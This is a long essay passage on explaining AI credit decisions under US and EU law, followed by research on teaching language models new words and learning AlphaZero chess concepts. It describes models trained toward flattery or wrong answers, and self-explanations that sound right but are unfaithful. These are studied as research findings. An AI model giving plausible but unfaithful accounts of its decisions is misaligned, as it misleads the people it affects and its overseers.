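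A principal reason is therefore much less than a reason in Malle's sense. A scored factor helped to produce the result, but nobody has to have treated it as a ground for refusing. The bank can comply by giving a cause explanation of the score, without settling whether its network has reasons. However, the word "actually" means that the explanation has to be faithful, not just plausible.

The statement can be very short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The lender must name a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

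Lenders can design their own notices or use a sample form from the regulation's appendix. The form has a checklist of about two dozen phrases, including "Length of residence" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income", and a space for anything else. The checklist is the closest thing the United States has to an official vocabulary for refusing credit. If no phrase describes the factor a lender used, ticking the nearest one doesn't satisfy the regulation. The lender must change the form, or tick "other" and write in the factor.

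The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied these rules to AI. In one example, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. The lender might treat her profession as a sign of her future earnings and tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The CFPB thought this would probably break the law, because the algorithm had used her profession. In another, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods he bought.

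In the profession example, the words the lender needs already exist, but it makes the mistake of choosing a related, more familiar concept. A bank explaining h2 would be tempted to do the same, and the form would have no accurate phrase for it to use instead.

### Which of these rules still apply

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew this circular and dozens of other guidance documents in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). They included the earlier Circular 2022-03, in which the CFPB had told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. The CFPB argued that much of its guidance went beyond the law or added to the costs of complying with it. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. In late October 2026, its web page for the 2023 circular showed only that the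 content had moved to an archive.

The withdrawal probably changes less than it seems to, since the circulars never bound lenders. The phrase "actually considered or scored" and the example of the car come from the commentary, which still contained both in August 2026. The rule against ticking the nearest box comes from the regulation's appendix. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's opinion on how specific a lender must be about unusual data. A court could still conclude that "insufficient income" is an inaccurate description of somebody's profession, but it would have to base that on the regulation itself.

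Regulation B was also amended twice in 2026, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. A rule of 22 April removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A rule of 1 May reduced the data that lenders must report about small business loans, and lenders no longer have to report their reasons for refusing them. Neither summary mentions a change to the notices applicants receive.

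The April rule took effect on 21 July. On 29 October, two organisations sued to overturn it. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The amended regulation applies in the meantime, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

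The April rule doesn't concern notices, but it affects what people can do with them. Under the effects test, an applicant could challenge a criterion that looked neutral but disadvantaged a protected group. People who have lived at one address for decades tend to be older, so h2 could lower the scores of older applicants with debts, even though age isn't one of the network's inputs. The long-term resident might first have suspected this from a notice that mentioned length of residence. The CFPB now holds that the Act doesn't allow this kind of claim. He would still get the same notice, but he couldn't use it to make that argument unless the lawsuit succeeds or a court reads the Act differently.

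### What the bank could write

The long-term resident (income 0.55, debt 0.6, years at address 0.8) scored 0.3, below the required 0.5, because of h2. The table compares some reasons the bank could give him, starting with phrases from the official form.

| Reason given | Does it match the network? | What he might do |
|---|---|---|
| Income insufficient for amount of credit requested | No, because the network doesn't receive the amount | Ask for a smaller loan |
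| Excessive obligations in relation to income | It describes h1 but leaves out h2 | Pay off some of his debt |
| Length of residence | The network used it, but only together with debt | Wait until he has lived there longer |
| Excessive obligations in relation to income; length of residence | Both counted, but the connection is missing | Pay off debt and wait |
| Your debt counted for more because you have lived at your address for a long time | Yes | Ask why, or object |

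"Length of residence" is the most troubling of these. It is on the official form, the network did score it, and the commentary uses this phrase to show that a lender may leave out the direction of the effect. The example assumes that the residence was too short. The long-term resident would probably assume the same and stay where he is, which would lower his score further. The bank could have misled him while arguably complying with the commentary.

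The last reason in the table is accurate and uses only everyday words. Regulation B would allow the bank to give it, but the commentary doesn't require the bank to describe how a factor affected the applicant, as this reason does. The main obstacle here is that American law requires a list of factors and h2 is a relationship between two of them, not that we lack the words.

The bank also has to decide which factors are the principal ones. The commentary suggests two methods, which work best for a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The other does the same using the average among all applicants.

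The network doesn't award separate points for debt and residence, because h2 lowers the score for the two together. Instead of points, the bank could use Shapley values, which divide the difference between two applicants' scores among the inputs. The newcomer only just passed, with a score of exactly 0.5. Suppose one other applicant also only just passed, with an income of 0.45, a debt of 0.4 and 0.6 for years at the address.

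| Long-term resident compared with | Income | Debt | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Other borderline applicant | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Average of the two | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

He falls short of the newcomer only in years at the address, but when he is compared with the other borderline applicant, his debt counts three times as much as his residence. The two factors tie on average, so a slightly different group of borderline applicants would put one or the other first. The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two methods it describes. The bank could therefore defend listing either factor first, but it would have trouble defending a notice that omitted one of them, because the commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason.

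This becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. Lucie's lender, SmartCredit, used about 100,000 numbers about her. Suppose her score is 100 points too low, and the shortfall is spread over a thousand inputs, none of which lowered her score by more than one point. The four largest would account for at most 4% of it. A notice listing those four would be accurate but would explain almost nothing about why she was turned down. The lender could instead group several hundred inputs under a heading such as "online activity", but that is no more specific than "purchasing history". It would need a precise term for whatever those inputs had in common, and they might have nothing in common that people would recognise.

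The loan agent raises a different problem, because no person makes its decisions. Regulation B treats any method of assessing applicants as judgmental unless it is a statistically sound scoring system, so an agent built on a language model probably counts as judgmental. The commentary then requires the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". Suppose the agent reports that it refused an applicant because of two missed payments. The bank might argue that the agent reviewed them, since they were in the applicant's file. But in the earlier test, removing the missed payments hardly changed the agent's decisions, so they were probably not a principal reason.

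### The ten-euro phone contract

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as too great a risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a final decision, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed this right.

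The customer then asked another court to enforce the decision, but that court wasn't sure what the firm had to give her. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the Vienna Administrative Court thought she should receive at least the data behind each factor, the formula that produced her score and the values that went into it. It asked the EU's highest court for guidance, including on how to verify that the information was accurate.

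In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Under earlier guidelines, companies didn't always have to disclose the full algorithm. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that the court went further, because under its ruling a company that disclosed only the algorithm would still have failed to explain the decision.

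This rules out simply giving our applicant the formulas for h1 and h2, even though that explanation would be completely faithful.

The court also suggested an explanation that might be enough. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed eight years earlier. However, the court left the Austrian court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in this case.

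Companies often refuse to explain their scores because the method is a trade secret. The court ruled that national law can't exclude the right in every case that involves a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information for this reason must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) had advised the court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the year before that the information should be complete enough for the person to check its accuracy and to check that there was a causal link between the criteria and the result. That standard is demanding, because the rejected customer has only one result and could hardly confirm a causal link without trying different data.

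The ruling would help the long-term resident more than the American rules. The bank could truthfully tell him any of the following:

- With an income of at least 0.65, he would have got the loan.
- With a debt of 0.46, he would have got the loan.
- With 0.4 or less for years at his address, he would have got the loan.

Only the last one shows that his long residence counted against him, and a bank that wanted to avoid an argument would choose one of the others. But the ruling also requires the bank to explain how it used his data. A letter explaining this might read: "We looked at your income, your debts and how long you have lived at your address. Your debts counted for more because you have lived there a long time. If you had lived there half as long, with the same income and debts, you would have got the loan."

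This letter is short, uses no technical terms and describes the effect of h2 accurately. A European bank could therefore state this decision in the terms the law requires. Doing so is easy only because the network is so small. If a thousand hidden units had each contributed a little, the bank would have to decide which of their effects to mention, and a few counterfactuals would show only how the network treats a few files similar to his.

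### The main elements of a decision

The GDPR right mostly concerns decisions made without real human involvement. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that a score can count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. But the right might not apply if a reviewer at the bank studies the long-term resident's file, sees the score of 0.3 and decides for herself to refuse him.

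Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Someone who believes such a decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation has to cover the role of the AI system and the "main elements of the decision taken".

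It is hard to tell whether anyone can use this right yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the EU amended it with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't cover it directly, and on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026.

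But the rule that makes a system high-risk is Article 6, which is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that its credit network won't legally be high-risk until December 2027, and that Article 86 doesn't apply to it before then. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant may therefore be unable to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, or even after that if her bank keeps its old network.

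In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, Europe's largest consumer organisation, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should guide how authorities interpret Article 86, because the Act uses similar wording and has a similar purpose. On this reading, an explanation must tell the person enough to decide whether to complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. It should cover what the system is for, which data it used and how the data led to the outcome. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain one.

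BEUC hopes that explanations could reveal that a system used biased data or that nobody tested it properly, which is more than an explanation of a single decision can deliver. The bank's letter about debt and long residence would be just as true whether h2 came from the prejudices of the bank's old assessors or from a real pattern of defaults. BEUC is also campaigning for official guidelines that would adopt its reading, so its paper is better evidence of what consumer groups want than of what courts will require. BEUC concedes in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR already provides for an explanation.

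The phrase "main elements" seems sensible for a decision that a person makes with a network's help. If the reviewer refuses the long-term resident because she agrees that his debts are too high, her judgment is a main element, and she can state it as a reason explanation. If she only followed the score, the score is the main element, and giving him her opinion of his debts would be like ticking the nearest box on the American form.

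### Inscrutable or merely unintuitive

The long-term resident might understand every word of the bank's European letter and still not see why a debt should count for more because somebody hasn't moved. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), argue that people often confuse two complaints about such systems. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous and entangled for anyone to follow. It is unintuitive if people can follow a rule but can't think of a sensible explanation for why it should hold.

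SmartCredit is inscrutable. Our credit network isn't, but its unit h2 is unintuitive. A system can be both, and making it less inscrutable often reveals that it is unintuitive. If researchers simplified SmartCredit to 20 clear rules, Lucie might discover that one of them depended on her taste in French films.

Existing laws deal mainly with inscrutability. The American commentary even covers unintuitive factors. A lender must disclose the age of a car as a factor whether or not the applicant can see its relevance, but doesn't have to explain the connection. The European ruling requires a company to explain more about how it used the data, but not to show that the relationship between the data and the decision makes sense.

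Naming h2 something like "settled-debt risk" wouldn't help much with this problem, because people still wouldn't know why it should affect a loan.

Selbst and Barocas think intuition is an unreliable test, because people can invent a sensible story for a false pattern and may reject a true one they can't explain. They propose that developers document how they built a model, including what they trained it to predict, which data they used and what other choices they made. Others could then judge whether relying on a strange pattern was justified.

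The documentation would give the long-term resident an argument that no description of h2 alone could. It would show that the bank trained its network to match human assessors' scores, not to predict who would repay, which leaves open whether people with debts and long residence default more often. He could reasonably demand that the bank check its repayment records before using h2 against him.

### Grounds that someone can contest

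Many lawyers would say that an applicant needs grounds she can contest and doesn't need to know how a network works. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling supports this view, because the court linked the right to an explanation to the right to challenge the decision. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what people need to see depends on their other rights. Someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right not to suffer discrimination has to see which factors a company used.

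On this view, the lack of a name for h2 matters less than it first appears to. To correct a mistake, the long-term resident needs to know what figure the bank had for his debt. To argue that it is unfair to hold long residence against anyone, he needs to know that the bank did so. He can do both without a name for h2. To claim discrimination, he would need figures on how the network treats whole groups of people, and an explanation of his own case wouldn't supply those, whatever words it used.

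But contesting the stated ground helps him only if it was the real one. Suppose the bank tells him only that his debt was too high. He finds that the bank recorded his debt as 0.6 when it should have been 0.5, and the bank corrects the figure. His score rises from 0.3 to 0.45, but the bank refuses him again because h2 is taking 0.15 off his score. He couldn't contest that because the bank never told him about it. So although he doesn't need an account of the mechanism, somebody has to check the stated ground against it.

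In Europe, an authority or a court can do this, at least when the company claims trade secrecy. In the United States, the officials who supervise lenders do much of this work. The CFPB said in its 2025 notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that other federal agencies and the states share many of its powers. In September 2026, state bank supervisors released a framework for examining lenders' use of AI, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

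Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio and colleagues warn that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They wrote *Managing explanations* (2025) for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world. They add that most official guidance on managing the risks of models doesn't mention explainability by name. The guidance assumes that a bank can document, test and review its models, which is hard with a complex neural network, and harder still if the bank bought the network from another company.

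They suggest that regulators may have to accept less explainable models in return for better performance, provided that banks assess and control the risks. This is reasonable for a bank's internal risk management, where a supervisor can limit how much the bank relies on the model. It fits less well with the duty to tell an applicant why she was refused. Regulation B has no exception for models that perform well, and accurate decisions about other applicants don't help the long-term resident.

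Checking a notice can be easier than explaining a whole network. If the bank tells the long-term resident that it rejected him only because of his debt, an examiner can rerun his file with his years at the address changed to 0.4 and everything else the same. The system will approve him, which shows that the notice left something out. The examiner needs access to the system and has to think of changing that input, but she doesn't need a name for what the network computed.

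## Can people and machines learn new words from each other?

The bank's European letter accurately described the effect of h2 in everyday English, but it took a whole sentence. Hewitt and colleagues think people and neural networks should instead share neologisms, new words for concepts like this one that existing words do not name concisely. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and they treat understanding a machine as a problem of communication. People could use a neologism to tell a model exactly what they mean, or to refer to a concept that only the model has.

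Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. They suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that human players had never thought of and still don't understand. This is a guess, but if there was a pattern, players would need a way to refer to it before they could discuss where else it applies.

### What makes a word useful

A useful word leaves out a lot of detail, but not too much. Hewitt and his co-authors point out that nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because it would hardly ever apply. "Thing" applies to almost everything and so conveys little. "Doomscroll" is fairly precise and "vibe" is fairly vague, but both are useful enough that people keep saying them. Explanations of networks can also be too detailed or too general. The full arithmetic has too much detail, while a remark like "AlphaZero doesn't mind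 giving up material for a better position" is too general to predict many moves.

Words also combine with other words. English speakers who know "house" can understand "houseboat" and "courthouse", and chess players can discuss a plan using terms like "fork" (one piece attacking two others at once). A reviewer at the bank with a word for h2 could ask whether a file had a lot of it, or whether it mattered more than income.

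The new word also has to name something people are close to understanding. Hewitt and his co-authors take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what learners can do with help but not yet alone. If a concept is far beyond everyone's understanding, naming it only gives people a label to repeat.

A new label such as sentiment-M can stop researchers from seeing human concepts in a machine too readily. But a label without misleading associations also lacks helpful ones, so an applicant would learn nothing from the label "h2" until somebody explained it.

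Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can do something useful with it, such as getting better answers from a model. This test is sensible for someone instructing a chatbot but less suitable for someone refused a loan, because a word can help people control a system without accurately describing why the system made a particular decision.

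### Are existing words enough?

One objection is that people already have all the words they need. They often learn something new by combining familiar ideas in a longer description, and they can't understand a concept that nobody can describe. Hewitt and his co-authors agree that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but they reply that long descriptions get in the way of thinking and talking. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't easily build other expressions from that description.

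If a description is always possible, as this reply implies, the bank can always give a true explanation without a word for the concept, but the explanation will be longer. The extra length matters most to people who use the concept often. The reviewer might discuss h2 with her colleagues every day, so a word would save her time. The long-term resident reads only one letter about it, and would probably find a sentence easier than a new word plus its definition.

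The reply is stronger for complicated concepts. The sentence about h2 is short because h2 depends on only two inputs. A description of a concept that depends on 200 inputs might run to several pages, and few people could keep it in mind while considering whether the concept was fair. A word might then help people reason about the concept as well as save time, if they had some way to learn what the word meant.

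Other researchers would prefer a complete map of a network's parts and what each one does. Hewitt and his co-authors doubt that this would work for large models. They note that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but that the map was not enough to understand the worm. Some researchers also want explanations with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and his co-authors reply that every explanation leaves something out, and that nobody would explain a computer program by describing the atoms in the chip.

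### Adding a word to a language model

A language model stores each item in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it uses whenever that item appears in a text. Neologism learning adds one more:

1. Researchers add a new item to the vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, usually copied from a neutral existing word.
2. They freeze every other number in the model.
3. They collect questions that end with a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. Each question comes with a preferred answer that fits the intended meaning and a rejected answer that doesn't.
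4. They adjust the new embedding until the model favours the preferred answers.
5. People can then use the word in ordinary sentences when they talk to the model.

Since nothing else has changed, the model treats any prompt without the new word exactly as it did before.

Step 4 needs a measure of how well the embedding is doing. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, got their best results from a loss with two parts. Let c be the increase in the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability since training began, and r the same for the rejected answer. Then:

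loss = −log σ(β·(c − r)) − log σ(β·c), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in c and r. If β is 0.2, the loss before training is 1.39, since c and r are both 0. If training raises c to 5 and lowers r to −5, the loss falls to 0.44. Training could also widen the gap between the answers by making both less likely, for example with c at −5 and r at −15. The gap is again 10, but the loss is 1.44 because the second part of the loss penalises a drop in the preferred answer's likelihood.

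Hewitt and colleagues first tried neologism learning on Gemma, a family of language models from Google, in three small experiments. In the first, they asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. The ordinary model's answers were never the right length. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a trained word, many more answers were the right length.

In the second experiment, on variety, they asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing gives a 69% chance of finding the right number within 10 guesses. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. They then trained a new word on pairs of answers, where the preferred answer was a fresh attempt and the rejected answer was the attempt before it. With that word in the request, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

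In both cases, the researchers were teaching the model a human concept. But any English speaker knows what "at least 600 words" means, and Gemma could presumably have defined it too. The experiments show that a trained word can make a model follow a request it otherwise ignores, but not that it ignored the request because it lacked the vocabulary.

In the third experiment, the researchers went in the other direction and trained a word meant to capture what *Gemma* rates as good. They had Gemma write and score several answers to each question, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. A request for an extremely good tiramisu recipe produced effusive prose, while a request for an extremely not good one produced a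 refusal on safety grounds.

The difference in scores is fairly small, though Gemma gives most answers a 4, which leaves little room for a larger one. The comparison was between two uses of the new word, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary word "good" would have worked as well. People also had to work out what Gemma's "good" meant by reading the answers. Training an embedding teaches the word only to the model, so a person still has to learn its meaning some other way.

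### Asking the model what the word means

One way to learn how a model interprets a new word is to ask it, which Hewitt and colleagues call self-verbalization in the follow-up study. They trained a small version of Gemma on new words for seven concepts, then asked it questions such as "What are some synonyms for {neologism}?" The training included only example answers, not definitions. Yet the model described answers that fit the word for "wrong answer" as showing a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

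As with other self-explanations, such a description may sound right without being true. The researchers therefore tested it by plug-in evaluation, in which they remove the new word from the request, put the description in its place, and see whether the model behaves the same way. They measured success by how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each version closed:

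gap closed = (result − normal result) / (training result − normal result)

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. Gemma gave "statement" as a synonym for this new word, and asking for "a statement answer" reduced the average to 7.0 sentences. That closes (42.9 − 7.0)/(42.9 − 1.2) = 86% of the gap. Scores above 100% mean the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

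| Concept | New word | Long description in English | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Using "like" a lot | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words did better than the long descriptions on average, but only because of one concept, "using 'like' a lot". Without it, the average would be 90% for the new words and 92% for the descriptions. So for most of these concepts, a paragraph of ordinary English controlled the model about as well as a word trained for the purpose. A single synonym usually worked less well, and synonyms did much worse overall.

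Gemma produced the long descriptions with help from a more powerful model, Gemini. Gemma answered 12 questions, and Gemini turned the answers into an instruction. The instruction may reflect patterns in the answers that Gemma never stated. The researchers suspect this happened with "like", because Gemma's replies were full of the word.

A description can also pass the plug-in test without being accurate. The training examples for "wrong answer" came from an instruction to give a factually wrong or otherwise incorrect answer. The description called for confused or unhelpful replies, often a random word or string of characters. It scored 127% because a random string is not a correct answer, but it would give a reader a poor idea of what the researchers had taught the model.

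Some of the synonyms may reflect the embeddings' starting words more than their training. The embedding for "short answer" began as a copy of the one for "accurate", and the model's synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The embedding for "using 'like' a lot" began as the one for "single", and the synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". However, "precise" closed 48% of the gap for short answers.

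### A synonym that only machines share

The oddest synonym, "lack", came from an informal test of a word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its response included "lack" and falsely described the tested word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the single-sentence target. One answer, a tiramisu recipe, included the lines "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

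"Lack" also worked on a version of Gemini, shortening its typical answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models the same way as the new word but, to people, seem unrelated to it. Asking for "a record answer" made almost no difference, so an unfamiliar request doesn't always shorten answers. Both models come from Google, so similar training may have given them the same association. The researchers also relied on their own sense of what people would understand, and some people might guess that "a lack answer" should be sparse.

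Machine-only synonyms are a problem for anyone who wants to use a model's own words as an explanation. Suppose the bank's chatbot gave "drift" as its reason for refusing people, and a plug-in test showed that the word had the right effect on its decisions. An applicant would still interpret "drift" as an English speaker does, so she could end up with a false belief about why she was refused.

### Starting from concepts people already had

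All seven concepts behind the 83% result were human ones. The researchers created the training examples by giving a model English instructions, such as to flatter the user as much as possible, so they already knew that an English description existed. The result shows that a model can often recover such a description from examples, but not that ordinary language is nearly good enough for describing machine concepts, such as the one behind move 37.

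The follow-up also tested a concept with no obvious English description. The researchers trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a standard answer. They trained it together with words for "short" and "containing numbers". Gemma produced the right kind of answer 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time with five examples instead. When the researchers asked for all three qualities at once, the new words scored 0.48 and examples scored 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Gemma had learned something that would be hard to request in English, but the experiment tested how well people could control the model, not whether they could learn what such answers had in common.

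The models also had some difficulty combining the new words with ordinary language. Words trained in a single sentence pattern closed about 101% of the gap when the request used that pattern, but 75% across several different phrasings. Training on 16 patterns raised the 75% to 96%, and raised the share closed on requests for two concepts at once from 52% to 76%.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) ran a similar experiment on Mistral 7B, a model from another company. They compared each new word with the plain English instruction behind its training examples.

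| Concept | New word | Plain English instruction | Both new words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 words | 95.5% | 94.8% | 84.5% |
| Suitable for young schoolchildren | 69.2% | 85.7% | 23.4% |

The new word was no better than English for short answers and clearly worse for child-friendly ones. Using both words together nearly eliminated the second effect. When Park and colleagues asked the model to explain its word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes coined others, such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple for everyone. They think these were probably failed attempts to produce the trained word, so they are weak evidence that models can name their own concepts.

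Work in 2026 has mostly used new words to control models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) uses them to give a frozen model skills that it can combine with those it already has. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) also trained models to recognise and name a behaviour using a new word, but they did this to make training safer, not to give people new vocabulary.

*KoAGE* (2026) studies how well models learn new words coined by Korean speakers. When asked how a word had been formed, models tended to keep their existing analysis of a familiar word even when they had the correct definition. This gives some support for using new labels, at least for communicating with models, because models may keep applying their old analysis to a familiar word. *KoAGE* also simulated communities in which a new word might emerge. No new word emerged with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, but one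 did in 65 to 100% of cases with the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026. Models can evidently coin words, but these were words for things that people had already named.

### Learning chess concepts without words

Schut and colleagues tried to teach people AlphaZero's own concepts without naming them. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, each concept was a direction in the activity of one layer of AlphaZero's network.

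AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for the simplest direction along which the activity was higher at every step of the preferred continuation. Here is an invented layer with three units:

| Step | Activity in the preferred continuation | Activity in a worse continuation |
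|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.9, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |

The direction (0, 1, 0) involves only one unit and separates the two continuations, giving 0.9 against 0.3 and then 0.8 against 0.2. The method favours directions that involve few units by keeping the sum of the absolute values of their numbers small. Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For those, the researchers looked for a direction along which the activity was lower.

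To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, they chose ones where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the resulting concepts in two ways:

- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A teachable concept had to help it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
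- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in the activity produced by human games, and again from those produced by AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both steps. "Novel" here means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but a human player may still have thought of it. Schut and her co-authors say novelty is hard to judge directly because describing a concept in words will make it sound like existing ones. They add that a truly new concept may need a new term.

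Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles took part. A chess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four positions per concept in each phase. They first chose moves without help, then studied the same positions along with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally chose moves in new positions involving the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it. The researchers never told the grandmasters what the concepts were.

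| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the positions, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a pawn could drive it away, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance makes up for the apparent waste of time by weakening the defence around the opponent's king. White can later give up its queen, the most valuable piece, and get the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept got none of the four positions right beforehand and two of the four afterwards.

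Schut and her co-authors describe their study as only a proof of concept. The grandmasters' performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The researchers also suggest that seeing AlphaZero's moves may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players at this level do so anyway. The earlier version of AlphaZero had to learn more from a concept's own positions than from random ones, but no grandmasters studied random positions for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the players learned about particular concepts.

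Even so, the results suggest that people can learn something from a network's concepts without having words for them. The grandmasters could do so because they are already very good at finding patterns in chess positions. Schut and her co-authors had trouble putting the concepts into words themselves. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and say it isn't obvious what the positions for another concept have in common.

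A chess player only needs to find the right move, but people who ask for reasons usually want to do something that requires words. The reviewer at the bank might learn to recognise cases of h2 by studying 20 files, as the grandmasters studied positions. She would still have to describe h2 before she could write to the long-term resident about it, and he would need that description to argue that it was unfair.

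### Learners who are not experts

Laypeople can learn a strategy from a machine if the strategy is simple enough. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to play a game in which they collected points by moving through a network of linked dots. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People dislike losses, and in groups without machines only 1 of 600 participants discovered this strategy. A learning program found it within minutes.

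The researchers arranged players in five generations, and each new player watched someone from the generation before. In 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of those groups, although the later generations had no machines. About 30 to 50% of the later players in the mixed groups also mentioned accepting losses when asked to describe how they played.

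People learned the strategy by watching, and many could then describe it in everyday words. They needed no new term because "lose a little now to win more later" was already a familiar idea, though they had failed to apply it. This fits the view that existing words are enough, but it doesn't test whether they can explain an unfamiliar concept from inside a network.

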